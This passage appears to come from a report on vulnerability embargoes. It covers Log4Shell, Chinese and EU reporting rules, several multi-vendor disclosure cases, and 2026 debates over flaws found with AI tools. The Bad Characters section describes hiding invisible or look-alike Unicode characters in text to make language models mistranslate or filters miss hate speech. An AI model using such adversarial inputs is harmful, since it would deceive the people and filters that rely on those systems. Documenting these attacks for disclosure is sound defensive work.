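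One technology company told the Cyber Safety Review Board that scanning for vulnerable systems jumped less than two hours after publication. Five days later, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw 400 attempts per second. Israel's cyber agency observed about 3 million attempts. Many of these were harmless scans by security companies and researchers, which defenders often couldn't distinguish from attacks. Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, estimated that 57% of the exploitation activity it saw in the first week came from known malicious actors.

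One security company investigated several ransomware cases from January to March 2022 that began with Log4j, and another, Check Point, saw state-backed attackers using the flaw. But the board did not learn of any significant attack on critical infrastructure, and judged that exploitation had been lower than many experts predicted. It was cautious about this finding because many organisations kept no record of Log4j attacks, reporting was mostly voluntary, and no central body collected the figures.

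The effort of responding is better documented. On 17 December, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks. One cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on it, roughly a year's work for 16 people. Other organisations told the board that responding had delayed important work, including fixes for other flaws. Some of this effort must have gone into the repeated releases, but the board did not estimate how much.

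### Would telling vendors early have worked?

Apache considered an embargo but judged it impractical because so many products used Log4j. The private report therefore stayed with Apache. No other vendor had the fix to test, no coordinator looked for affected companies, and nobody had agreed on a publication date.

Embargoes can work when several parties must act, although the board noted that they may be impractical. Spectre and Meltdown stayed secret for seven months, and the companies involved could name the chip makers and operating-system developers whose fixes would protect most users. But thousands of vendors each had to find and replace their own copy of Log4j.

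If Apache had privately told the 50 largest software companies, each would have had to ask engineers across the company to search their products for Log4j. Some of those engineers would have wondered why, looked at Log4j's public repository and seen the proposed changes. A single sentence about JNDI lookups in Log4j would have revealed most of the attack, whereas an outsider who heard a rumour about Spectre still had difficult research to do. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called the Log4j flaw "unbelievably simple" to exploit. Speakers at the Black Hat conference had already shown in 2016 how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run code.

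The 50 companies would also have been a small part of the total. CISA opened a public list of affected products on 13 December with help from the researcher Kevin Beaumont and the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, and many other researchers then added to it. An embargo would have ruled out asking openly for help in this way.

Before the flaw became public, Apache might have helped users by warning the few companies that run web application firewalls for a large number of websites. These firewalls screen requests before they reach a program, and many security teams used them to block attacks. Apache could have warned the companies without knowing who used Log4j. Google released a firewall rule on 11 December, two days after the flaw became public. With a few days' notice, it could have had one ready when the flaw came out. The rules would not have stopped every attack, because people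 soon shared ways to disguise the instruction, but they would have given users more time to patch.

Apache could also have announced that an important Log4j update was coming, as OpenSSL has done before some security releases. Companies could then have used the days before the release to find their copies of Log4j. The announcement would also have drawn attackers to the repository, so it would have made sense only if the developers had kept the fix out of the repository until the release.

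Neither step would have protected most users by the day of publication. Many were waiting for a vendor that was waiting for another vendor, and even a finished update can go unused for months. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which 45% of companies that manage computer systems for others took over three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

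### China's two-day rule

A company that learns of a flaw early may also have to report it to a government. Rules that China issued in July 2021 require a company to report a flaw in its own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovering it. The Cyber Safety Review Board took this to cover any Alibaba products that contained Log4j. The deadline was 26 November, counting from the engineer's email to Apache. The Chinese government told the board that Alibaba informed the ministry on 13 December, 17 days late and four days after the flaw became public.

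In late December, Western and Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a threat-information partnership because it had been slow to report Log4Shell. The board could not verify the reason and found no detailed public explanation. When it asked the Chinese government, an attaché at the embassy in Washington read out a statement from the ministry and refused to answer further questions. The statement praised Alibaba for finding the flaw and telling the software's makers, but did not mention a sanction.

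The board thought the engineer had acted responsibly and worried that punishment would deter others from reporting flaws abroad. It also feared that the two-day rule would let the Chinese government exploit flaws before vendors could fix them. We can't judge from Log4Shell whether this fear is justified, because the ministry, by the government's account, heard about the flaw after the public did. If Alibaba had met the deadline, the ministry would have known 13 days before the public and three days before Apache's developers posted their first proposed change.

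Another article in the rules forbids publishing a flaw during "major national events" without the consent of the Ministry of Public Security. In the board's reading, a finder may still tell the vendor that must write the fix. But if that vendor is Chinese, the government might be able to stop it from publishing on the agreed date.

The two-day rule matters most in a long embargo. If a coordinator told a Chinese vendor, such as an AI developer, at the start of a 45-day embargo, the ministry could know about the flaw for 43 of those days. The other participants can avoid this only by telling that vendor late or leaving it out, as CERT/CC allows.

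### The European duty to report exploited flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report flaws to governments, but only those that attackers are already exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, this duty took effect on 11 September 2026. Most of the act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

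According to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, the manufacturer's reporting deadline starts to run once an initial assessment shows with sufficient certainty that someone is exploiting a flaw in its own product, even if the investigation is unfinished. The fine for missing the deadline can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue.

The warning goes first to a national incident-response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU base, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. If the product is sold throughout the EU, 27 national teams and ENISA receive the warning. Product regulators may also receive some of the information.

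The law has some protections for secrecy. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October 2026, the first team may delay sharing the report or withhold it from the others in exceptional circumstances, including at the manufacturer's request. If the manufacturer states that one of the legal grounds for delay applies, ENISA initially receives only part of the report. Help Net Security reports that ENISA adds a flaw to its public database only after a fix or other remedy exists and the manufacturer agrees. Manufacturers must also tell affected users without undue delay, but Mondaq reports that the Commission believes they can leave out technical details that would help attackers.

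The duty applies to companies outside the EU if they sell products there, but generally not to standalone cloud services, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper. It may not cover a closed AI model that people use only through a website. A manufacturer must notify the authorities of a flaw in someone else's component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. Otherwise it must still tell the component's maintainers, according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm. The reporting duty for organisations that support open-source projects, which would probably include Apache, begins on 11 December 2027.

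If this law had applied in 2021, it would probably not have required anyone to report Log4Shell to a government before the public knew about it. The only recorded activity before 9 December looked like a test, and the law requires a report only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. After that date, many manufacturers might each have had to file a report within 24 hours while searching for their copies of Log4j.

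The European duty conflicts with an embargo less than the Chinese duty does, because it begins about when CERT/CC says an embargo should end. Suppose attackers start using the image-file flaw against Alder's photo viewer while Birch and Cedar are still writing their fixes. Alder must send its warning within a day, and up to 28 public bodies may then learn of a flaw that also affects the other two companies. If the group publishes within Google Project Zero's seven-day limit for exploited flaws, those bodies will have known for about six days.

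## How have other embargoes with many vendors ended?

Apache never attempted an embargo for Log4Shell, and the embargo on Spectre and Meltdown ended six days early. The five embargoes below went better, though none went entirely to plan. In most of them, some information came out early, and people still disagree about whether anyone broke the embargo on KRACK or SegmentSmack.

| Case | Vendors told | Planned length | Who coordinated | How it ended | Who was unready |
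|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw, 2008 | About 150 | 14 weeks until the patches, then a month until the details | The finder and CERT/CC | Patches came out on time, details 16 days early | Many operators, who had yet to install the patch |
| KRACK, 2017 | A few at first, then many | About six weeks, later extended to three months | The finder, then CERT/CC | Publication on the later date, with one fix 47 days before it | Unclear |
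| SegmentSmack, 2018 | Linux distributors and FreeBSD, at least | Unclear | CERT/CC, at least in part | Publication on 6 August, with a disputed claim of a break | Readers of a public security list, who heard two days late |
| LogoFAIL, 2023 | Three main firmware suppliers and many device makers | 152 days | CERT/CC | Publication on the agreed date, with one advisory eight days before it | Two of the three suppliers, according to the third |
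| Trojan Source, 2021 | 19, then Linux distributors | 99 days | The finders, then CERT/CC | Publication on the agreed date | Several programming-language teams, some by choice |

KRACK and Trojan Source stayed secret for about seven weeks after CERT/CC joined, close to its default embargo of 45 days. The DNS embargo lasted more than twice as long as the default, and the LogoFAIL embargo lasted more than three times as long.

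### The DNS flaw: a patch that gave little away

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.net into the numerical address of a computer. Internet providers run servers called resolvers, which look up names for their customers and store the answers. A resolver attaches a random number to each query and accepts the first reply with the same number. There are only 65,536 possible numbers, so an attacker can try to guess the right one and send a forged reply before the real one arrives.

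In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to keep guessing until a resolver accepted a forged DNS reply. *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008) explains that the attacker asks the resolver for a series of made-up names, such as foo1.example.net and foo2.example.net. Each name makes the resolver send a new query, which gives the attacker another chance to forge the reply. The forged reply names the attacker's server as the one that handles every address in example.net. One correct guess redirects everyone who uses that resolver to reach example.net, and Kaminsky could get one in less than ten seconds.

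The weakness was in the design of DNS, so almost every vendor's product had it. According to ADTmag's *Massive Patch Coming for DNS Vulnerability* (2008), 16 researchers met at Microsoft in March to plan a response. The vendors agreed to release patches together in July and to withhold the details for another month. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), a case study by a CERT/CC staff member, describes how CERT/CC then approached about 150 vendors in two rounds. In the first, it asked who had written their own DNS software, without giving any details. In the second, it sent the technical description and the timetable. This let CERT/CC look for affected vendors without telling all of them what was wrong.

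The patches came out on schedule on 8 July. ADTmag reported that some large internet providers, including Comcast, had received them early and had begun installing them.

Unlike most patches, this one revealed little about the flaw it fixed. It made the resolver send each question from a randomly chosen port, a numbered channel on the computer, so a forger had to guess the port as well. This raised the number of combinations from 2¹⁶ to as many as 2³², or more than 4 billion. One DNS program had worked this way for years, and the change made every kind of guessing harder, so it didn't point to Kaminsky's trick in particular. On the day of the release, Rich (2008) noted in *Dan Kaminsky Discovers Fundamental Issue In DNS* that the fix did not immediately reveal the flaw.

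The second stage, in which everyone knew a serious flaw existed but few knew what it was, lasted only 13 days. Kaminsky asked researchers not to speculate in public, but many did. One of them, Halvar Flake, published a guess that was close but incomplete. On 21 July the security company Matasano, which Kaminsky had briefed by phone, posted the missing details and quickly took them down. natron, who had a copy from a news reader, thought Matasano might have published a prepared text by accident (*Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, 2008). Attack code followed on 23 July. CircleID lists reports of possible attacks on 28 July, and Faber dates the first confirmed ones to 30 July, a week before Kaminsky's planned talk.

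In *The DNS Vulnerability*, Schneier argued that the details were bound to leak because too many people knew them and others were clever enough to work them out. The second reason seems stronger. About 150 vendors kept the secret for 14 weeks while nobody outside was looking for it, but the announcement then gave outside researchers a reason to look.

Faber also measured how quickly people patched by checking network traffic records for machines that still used a fixed port. Among home users, 70% were vulnerable at the start and 47% after the first weekend. A group of servers improved more slowly, from 62% at the start to about 25% after a month, when patching had mostly stopped. Faber concluded that the planned 30 days would have been enough, and that the leak caused attacks before people had finished patching. This is the coordinator's assessment of its own case, and the figures cover a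 limited set of networks. They suggest that another month of secrecy would have done little to protect the quarter of servers that were still vulnerable.

The patch also only partly fixed the flaw. According to Edge, one Linux developer successfully attacked a patched server in under ten hours over a fast local network. The vendors had known that random ports made the attack harder but not impossible.

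### KRACK: did OpenBSD have permission?

KRACK was a flaw in WPA2, the standard that encrypts most Wi-Fi traffic. An attacker within range could decrypt some of that traffic or insert data into it, according to CERT/CC's *Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) handshake traffic can be manipulated* (2017). The finder wrote in mid-July 2017 to the vendors whose products he had tested, and only then realised that the flaw was in the standard itself. He brought in CERT/CC, which notified a much larger group on 28 August. The flaw became public on 16 October.

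OpenBSD, a free operating system with a strong interest in security, released its fix on 30 August. Cuza (2017), in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, forwarded the finder's questions and answers about the case to a users' mailing list. According to the finder, OpenBSD received the report on 15 July, and its leader, Theo de Raadt, replied that it was "very discouraging" for a volunteer to write a fix and then hold it back for a month. The deadline was then around the end of August, and as a compromise the finder let OpenBSD patch silently, without saying what the patch was for. Fichtner (2017) objected in the same thread that 30 August was the end of August, so OpenBSD had kept to the original deadline and the finder had conceded nothing.

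*Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, an essay by the security researcher Jericho, lists KRACK as an embargo that OpenBSD broke "without regard to other vendors". That seems too harsh, because the finder says he had agreed to let OpenBSD publish. The mistake was to extend the embargo for the other vendors after giving OpenBSD that permission. CERT/CC's current rules for changing a disclosure date would have required him to settle the matter with OpenBSD before promising the others more time.

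The vendors that CERT/CC notified on 28 August had two days before a fix became public. They then worked for almost seven weeks while anyone could have studied that fix, though Jericho doesn't name anyone who did. Meanwhile, OpenBSD's users were protected 47 days before the flaw became public.

OpenBSD may have been left out of later embargoes because of this. *Embargoes handling*, a page on isopenbsdsecu.re, which assesses OpenBSD's security, records that de Raadt complained in 2018 about receiving no advance notice of L1 Terminal Fault from Intel. OpenBSD was also not included in the embargo for a flaw in Xorg, a widely used graphics program, and the page gives OpenBSD's past behaviour as the likely reason. CERT/CC relies on this kind of social penalty, but much of the harm falls on OpenBSD's users.

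The same site quotes grsecurity, which makes a hardened version of Linux and refuses to join any embargo. Grsecurity complains that embargoes conceal how quickly each vendor responds. The complaint is accurate, since customers of Birch and Cedar could not have seen which company finished first.

### SegmentSmack: late news rather than early news

SegmentSmack was a flaw that let an attacker slow down a Linux server with a few specially built packets that each set off a long calculation. CERT/CC's *TCP implementations vulnerable to Denial of Service* (2018) made it and a related flaw in FreeBSD public on 6 August 2018. SUSE (2018), a Linux company, credited the publication to researchers at FICORA, Finland's communications regulator, and released updates for its one affected product the same day.

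Jericho counts this as an embargo break among several vendors, but gives no details. The complaint recorded on the public security list is about delay. Matthew Garrett of Google posted there on 8 August, two days after CERT/CC published its note. Solar Designer replied that the post should have included more detail, since the private list already had it. Garrett (2018), in *Linux TCP implementation vulnerable to Denial of Service (CVE 2018-5390)*, called this a reasonable objection and apologised for the delay. Attackers could read CERT/CC's note during those two days, while administrators who relied on the list had to wait. Someone therefore needs to make sure that the news reaches all the defenders when an embargo ends.

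### LogoFAIL: one advisory eight days early

LogoFAIL was much like the flaw in Alder's photo viewer. When a computer starts, its firmware, the software that runs before the operating system, displays the manufacturer's logo. The code that read the logo's image file had flaws that could let an attacker get past Secure Boot, a check on what the computer loads. Binarly (2023), a firmware security company, at first thought the problem was in Lenovo computers, and took it to CERT/CC's VINCE platform after realising it was much more widespread. The flaws were in firmware from all three main PC firmware suppliers, AMI, Insyde and Phoenix. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Windows/Linux Firmware Attack*, the coordinated release covered nearly every company that makes such computers or their processors.

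Binarly reported the LogoFAIL flaws on 7 July 2023, and the parties agreed to publish on 6 December. Phoenix posted its advisory on 28 November, apparently by mistake, and removed it after a copy had become available elsewhere. Dark Reading's *Critical 'LogoFAIL' Bugs Offer Secure Boot Bypass for Millions of PCs* then identified the vulnerable versions of Phoenix's firmware. But Binarly also published a post on 29 November that described its research and marked some details as secret until 6 December, so the early advisory may not have given attackers much more information than Binarly's own publicity did.

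Phoenix later claimed in *How UEFI Security Vulnerabilities Are Fixed* that it was the only one of the three suppliers with a proper fix on the day of publication. Phoenix has an obvious interest in saying this about its competitors, especially after its own slip. Still, Binarly's *Blind Trust and Broken Fixes* (2024) makes the general problem plausible. It reports faulty repairs and says the company had not anticipated how hard it would be to coordinate so many vendors. A firmware supplier's fix also has to go through the laptop maker before it reaches owners, so for many of them the wait after 6 December probably mattered more than the eight days before it.

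### Trojan Source and Bad Characters

The most detailed study of a large embargo is *Talking Trojan* (Boucher and Anderson, 2022), written by two of the finders of the flaws involved. They had discovered related attacks on two kinds of software and reported both, which gave them a natural experiment, or unplanned comparison. Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), gives a full account of what happened.

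Both attacks misuse Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number. Unicode includes invisible characters that switch between left-to-right text, as in English, and right-to-left text, as in Arabic. In the Trojan Source attack, a programmer hides these characters in source code so that a reviewer sees the code in a different order from the one used by the compiler, which translates it for the machine. A line that looks like a harmless comment may be a command. The Bad Characters attack puts invisible or look-alike characters into ordinary text. Readers don't notice them, but a translation system produces the wrong sentence, or a filter misses hate speech.

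#### How the team told the toolmakers

The researchers thought of Trojan Source on 26 June 2021. Between 25 July and 4 August, they sent a two-page summary with suggested defences to 13 companies and open-source organisations that made compilers, code editors and code-hosting sites. Answering questions in separate email threads and web forms soon became a full-time job, so on 9 September they asked CERT/CC for help. It accepted the same day, set up a shared discussion on VINCE, and told more vendors, bringing the total to 19. On 18 October the researchers informed the private list for Linux distributors. The agreed publication date was 1 November, so the first recipient had 99 days to prepare, the vendors added by CERT/CC had at most 53, and the Linux distributors had 14.

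The embargo barely held. At the team's request, GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, searched its records for the attack and found two cases of recipients trying the technique in public before the release date, though nobody seems to have noticed at the time.

#### Who acted and who refused

The responses that Boucher describes varied widely:

| Response | Products |
|---|---|
| Warned users about the hidden characters or made them visible | GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket, Visual Studio Code, Emacs, Rust |
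| Took a partial measure | Visual Studio and Sublime Text ignore the characters; LLVM added a check to a separate tool |
| Added a defence after publication | GCC, and Julia, whose developers had received no advance notice |
| Declined to treat it as a bug | Java, Node.js |
| Made no firm commitment | Python, Go, C# |

Oracle, which maintains Java, replied that Trojan Source deceives human reviewers and that the Java team doesn't make review tools. Node.js runs code without compiling it first, so a false alarm would appear only when somebody ran the program. These arguments are reasonable, but they show a weakness of multi-party disclosure. Either the language or the editor can block the attack, so each team could leave the work to the other, and a longer embargo doesn't help if a vendor thinks it has nothing to fix.

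Commercial firms were more likely than non-profit projects to pay a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw (r = 0.46 across 19 organisations). With so few organisations, this correlation is only just distinguishable from chance. It is also of limited use here because it concerns payments rather than patches, which follow no clear pattern. Rust, a non-profit project, was among the most eager to help, while GCC, also non-profit, didn't advertise any private way to report a flaw. Microsoft protected the users of its code editor but made no commitment about its language, C#.

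Of the first 13 recipients, four used HackerOne and one used Bugcrowd to receive reports. These outside services usually answered within hours but closed many of the reports as harmless. They look for familiar kinds of flaw within limits set by each client, and Trojan Source was a new kind. The researchers usually got further by asking for one of the client's own employees to review the report. The eight organisations with in-house systems were not reliably better, and several reports to them stalled until the researchers wrote to someone they already knew there. Having a contact inside the organisation seems to have mattered more than the choice of system.

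#### Rewards for reporting separately

Nine of the first 13 recipients offered bounties, and five eventually paid a total of $11,232. Companies typically pay nothing for a flaw reported through CERT/CC. A finder who wants the money therefore has a reason to report to the paying companies first or keep them out of the shared case, and either choice makes an embargo harder to run. *Talking Trojan* (2022), a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, calls this a potentially dangerous conflict of incentives. Boucher recommends that bounty programmes also reward reports made through shared channels.

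The agreed publication date also caused the team academic trouble, because it fell while a conference was still reviewing their paper. The conference's organisers had given written permission to publish, but the reviewers rejected the paper, partly because press coverage had revealed who wrote it. Another conference later accepted it.

#### How the makers of language systems responded

The team also told four suppliers of large language-processing systems about Bad Characters. Most of the toolmakers acted, some after prodding, but these four suppliers did very little. Google had made its translation system resistant to look-alike and invisible characters, though not to characters that change text direction. According to the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Microsoft was later said to be working on a fix. More than two years after the reports, Boucher found virtually no other changes.

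He suggests several reasons. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Data scientists, unlike people who write operating systems, do not expect to ship urgent patches. Customers may expect less reliability from a language system, and the press paid much more attention to Trojan Source. A company's security and machine-learning teams can each assume the other will deal with the problem.

The cost of retraining can't be the whole explanation, because the team had also proposed cleaning up the text before it reached the model. The two disclosures also differed. The toolmakers had a publication date, a shared platform, CVE numbers and, in many cases, a bounty programme. The language companies heard from the researchers only through individual contacts, because the team doubted that bounty programmes would accept such flaws. The toolmakers became noticeably more attentive once CVE numbers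 appeared in the discussions, so the language companies might have done more under the same pressure. With only four language companies and one attack of each kind, the experiment can't show whether the responses differed because of the kind of product or the way the team reported the flaw.

### Why these cases can't give a success rate

Embargoes that fail attract more attention than those that work. Ruohonen, Rauti and colleagues observe in *A Case Study on Software Vulnerability Coordination* (2020) that outsiders often don't see coordination until problems expose it. When an embargo ends on time, several companies publish advisories on the same day, and few people have reason to write about the months of coordination before it.

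Jericho argues that an embargo among twenty vendors is far more likely to break than one between two. That is plausible, but the essay's evidence is a list of broken embargoes, ending with Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw that became public five days early. Because the list leaves out embargoes that held, it can't show how often embargoes break or how the risk grows with the number of vendors. Art Manion reported few leaks for CERT/CC, which suggests that embargoes usually hold, but he didn't say how many of its cases involved a large group of vendors.

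The count also depends on how one defines a broken embargo. Jericho includes Data Bounce, an Intel processor flaw, even though its finders waited until the agreed day to publish and Intel had chosen not to fix it. In another case, Dell released a fix for a flaw in AMD's code, and Jericho couldn't tell whether Dell had released it too early or used the wrong CVE number.

Other embargoes may have been broken without anyone noticing. Ramsauer and Lohmann (2020) looked for such cases in *The Sound of Silence*. Open-source developers normally discuss a change in public before adding it to the code, so the researchers searched for code changes that had no matching public discussion. They found 29 that fixed 12 security flaws. Each flaw could be detected this way between 2 and 179 days before its official disclosure. Attackers could have run the same search and learned of the flaws while they were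 still under embargo.

The five cases in the table aren't a random sample. All involved very widely used products, and four of the flaws had memorable names. Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the outcome, such as the finder, the coordinator or a vendor. Nobody could use these cases to calculate the chance that an embargo among, say, thirty companies would last 45 days.

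## How long does a flaw stay secret when others can find it too?

An embargo can fail even if everyone in it keeps quiet, because an outsider may find the flaw independently or work it out from a fix that one vendor has released. The chance of independent discovery grows with every week of waiting, which favours early release, but the risk that one vendor's fix reveals the flaw favours waiting until everyone can release together. By 2026 AI tools were making both kinds of discovery easier, and the maintainers of several open-source projects were arguing in public about whether embargoes still protected anyone.

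### Two estimates from 2017

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about three years, and then two teams found it within days of each other. To see how often different people find the same flaw, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in four open-source products. At least two separate parties had reported 340 of these flaws, or 12.7%.

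| Product | Flaws in the sample | Reported by a second party | Within one month | Within three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% | Not calculated | Not calculated |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% | 13.9% | 20.2% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% | Not calculated | Not calculated |

CERT/CC's default 45-day embargo falls between the last two columns. On these figures, the chance that someone else reports the same flaw during that time is 7% to 10% for Chrome and 14% to 20% for Android.

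Most of the duplicates came early, but a flaw that has survived a month is not necessarily safe. People have little reason to report a flaw after a patch is out, so the counting more or less stops then, and the rate may level off even if people are still finding the flaws. The count also leaves out criminals and intelligence agencies, who would keep such a discovery to themselves. Both problems make the measured rate lower than the true one. A smaller error makes the measured rate too high, because some second finders were probably following a well-known researcher's work and were not fully independent.

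The result also depends on what counts as a duplicate. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017), a set of slides for that summer's Black Hat conference, gave a rate of 6.2% for Chrome. The 10.8% in the table comes from the October revision, for which the researchers checked Chrome's duplicates by hand.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, produced much lower figures. It examined 207 flaws for which a private research group had working attacks, using data from 2002 to 2016. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. Within 90 days the figure was below 1%, according to Herr and colleagues. The attacks lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became known, although a quarter lasted no more than 18 months.

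Herr's team measured how often two people report the same flaw to its vendor, while Ablon and Bogart measured how much of one group's private collection later became public. Ablon and Bogart treated the group as a stand-in for a government agency, which would choose flaws that are useful in attacks, and such flaws may well be harder to find. About 60% of the group's flaws were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's, whose code outsiders can't read. Only 127 flaws had reliable dates, and RAND has not released the data for others to check.

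Figures from the bounty company Bugcrowd support the idea that the chance of a flaw being found again depends on the kind of flaw. Researchers there found 16.9% of the most severe flaws more than once, compared with 28.1% of those one level down.

For an ordinary embargo, the higher estimates are the better guide, because an embargo begins with the kind of report that Herr's team counted. Even these may be too low for a flaw that affects many vendors, since people examining any of the affected products might find it. Heavy scrutiny of a single product can also make rediscovery more likely. Jericho cites a 2009 Windows flaw that at least six researchers found independently.

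### Duplicate reports in 2026

On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, asked the public oss-security mailing list whether embargoes were still useful. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), he described a flood of reports from people using large language models (LLMs), the technology behind AI chatbots, to search code for flaws. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find the flaws an LLM had found, and to stop keeping them secret.

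Bachmeyer (2026) replied that he should, because an AI tool that can find a flaw for a well-meaning researcher can also find it for an attacker who asks a similar question, and that everyone should therefore treat the flaw as already public. The next day Lang (2026), of Red Hat's cryptography team, added that several independent groups using LLMs had reported the same flaws to Red Hat while the flaws were still under embargo. In May Bagnall (2026) estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, wrote that up to three reports of the same kernel issue had arrived within two days.

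These are impressions from busy maintainers, and nobody has repeated the 2017 studies with current data. Bagnall's estimate of a third is well above the 12.7% that Herr's team found, but it covers all valid flaws, and the team's sample was almost all serious ones. It is not far above Bugcrowd's 28.1% for less severe flaws, which dates from before AI tools were useful for this work. The bigger difference is in how quickly duplicates arrive. Android's duplicates in 2015 and 2016 came about a month and a half after the first report on average. With three reports in two days, even a one-week embargo would have little left to protect.

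The number of reports also causes accidental leaks, which are an older problem. Stanley wrote that his projects, which allow embargoes of up to 90 days, were having more accidents because they were trying to handle so many reports in private. Some embargoes broke before the fixes were ready or before Linux distributors had enough warning. His developers were also pasting embargoed reports into public AI services for help with the fixes. Bachmeyer thought that using a cloud service this way should count as breaking an embargo, because the service would become an attractive target for attackers.

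### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

The day after Stanley's first message, a Linux flaw called Copy Fail became public, along with a short program that let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori had found the nine-year-old flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*.

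Nobody had included distributors such as Debian and Red Hat in an embargo on Copy Fail, so its disclosure did not break one. James (2026), of the Gentoo distribution, pointed out on the list that day that kernel developers had already fixed the flaw in version 6.18.22. But many distributors stay on older versions and copy across only the fixes they know to be important, and nobody had told them about this one. When someone on the list called the kernel's disclosure process opaque and seemingly hostile, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who posts as Greg KH, asked, "Hostile to whom? Distros that do not follow the stable kernel releases?" He had a point, since a distributor that took every stable release would have had the fix, but his answer did not help users of the other distributions.

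Copy Fail led the researcher Hyunwoo Kim to look for similar flaws, and he soon found a pair now called Dirty Frag. Neither was reliable alone, but together they gave an attacker full control on most Linux distributions. Kim reported them privately on 30 April, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*.

Linux networking developers often fix a flaw openly, describing the change blandly, and explain its importance only to a closed list of security engineers. Kim followed this practice. The fix for one of the two flaws went into the public code on 5 May, but its importance was to stay secret until the embargo ended on 12 May.

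The secret lasted two more days. Brad Spengler, a security researcher who often points out such changes, posted a link to this one without comment. According to Jericho, another researcher, known as _SiCk, saw the link, worked out the flaw, wrote a working attack and published it on 7 May. _SiCk said he had no inside knowledge. Kim released his own account later that day, after consulting the distributors' list. The other flaw had no fix in the kernel yet, and users of Red Hat, Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and several other distributions had no update to install, according to Help Net Security.

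The hurried repair of 5 May also accidentally made another flaw exploitable, as Kim explained in a message that Schaumann (2026) quoted on the list. That flaw, nicknamed Fragnesia, stayed open for about nine days.

_SiCk inferred the Dirty Frag flaw from the public change, and nothing in his account suggests that he would have found it otherwise. This is unsurprising, since outsiders had spotted the Linux patches for Meltdown in much the same way in 2017, and Ramsauer and Lohmann had shown in 2020 that a simple search could pick out quiet security fixes. An embargo that hides only the meaning of a public fix depends on no skilled person examining that fix closely, and after Copy Fail many skilled people were reading changes to that part of the kernel.

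### Should flaws found with AI be secret at all?

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed on 6 May that any security bug found with AI be treated as public. In the exchange, preserved in Tarreau's reply, Torvalds argued that a bug that ordinary AI tools can find is by definition not a secret, and that hiding it only makes it harder to fix. Tarreau thought this was "only 99.9% true". He had used such tools and knew that skill and luck affect what they find, so a few reporters might have found something nobody else could. He added that most reporters wrongly believed this about themselves.

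A week earlier, Tarreau (2026) had told the oss-security list that embargoes now work against security, because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. In his own projects, he releases a fix at once, after removing needless detail from its description.

Kernel developers adopted a softer version of Torvalds's rule later in May, in guidance that Tarreau wrote. Under it, reporters should treat flaws found with AI as public, since several researchers tend to find the same one at about the same time (Slashdot, *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*). They should mention that they have code that triggers the flaw, but not post it, and send it privately if a maintainer asks. The private security list remains for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit, affect many users and give an attacker extra privileges (Linuxiac, *Linus Torvalds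 Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*). Dirty Frag would meet all of those conditions. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, noted that the makers of three major DNS servers seemed to have reached a view similar to Stanley's.

Much of the disagreement is about how much time and money an attacker would need to repeat a discovery. Some of Stanley's colleagues argued that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find a flaw with one only means that anyone with enough time and money could. Tarreau thought that a determined person could run a small model several times and eventually find the flaw. The company Aisle has tested part of this claim. Jericho quotes its report that eight out of eight small, cheap models spotted a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised as a discovery of its Mythos model. But Aisle had picked out the relevant code for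 them. Recognising a flaw in one page of code is much easier than finding it in millions of lines, so the test doesn't settle the question.

Stanley originally worried that a model trained on what users type might repeat an embargoed flaw to somebody else. His colleagues thought this unlikely to matter within 90 days, because new data takes about six months to reach a public model. Under some business licences, providers also promise to keep each customer's information separate. Stanley doubted that every provider would manage this.

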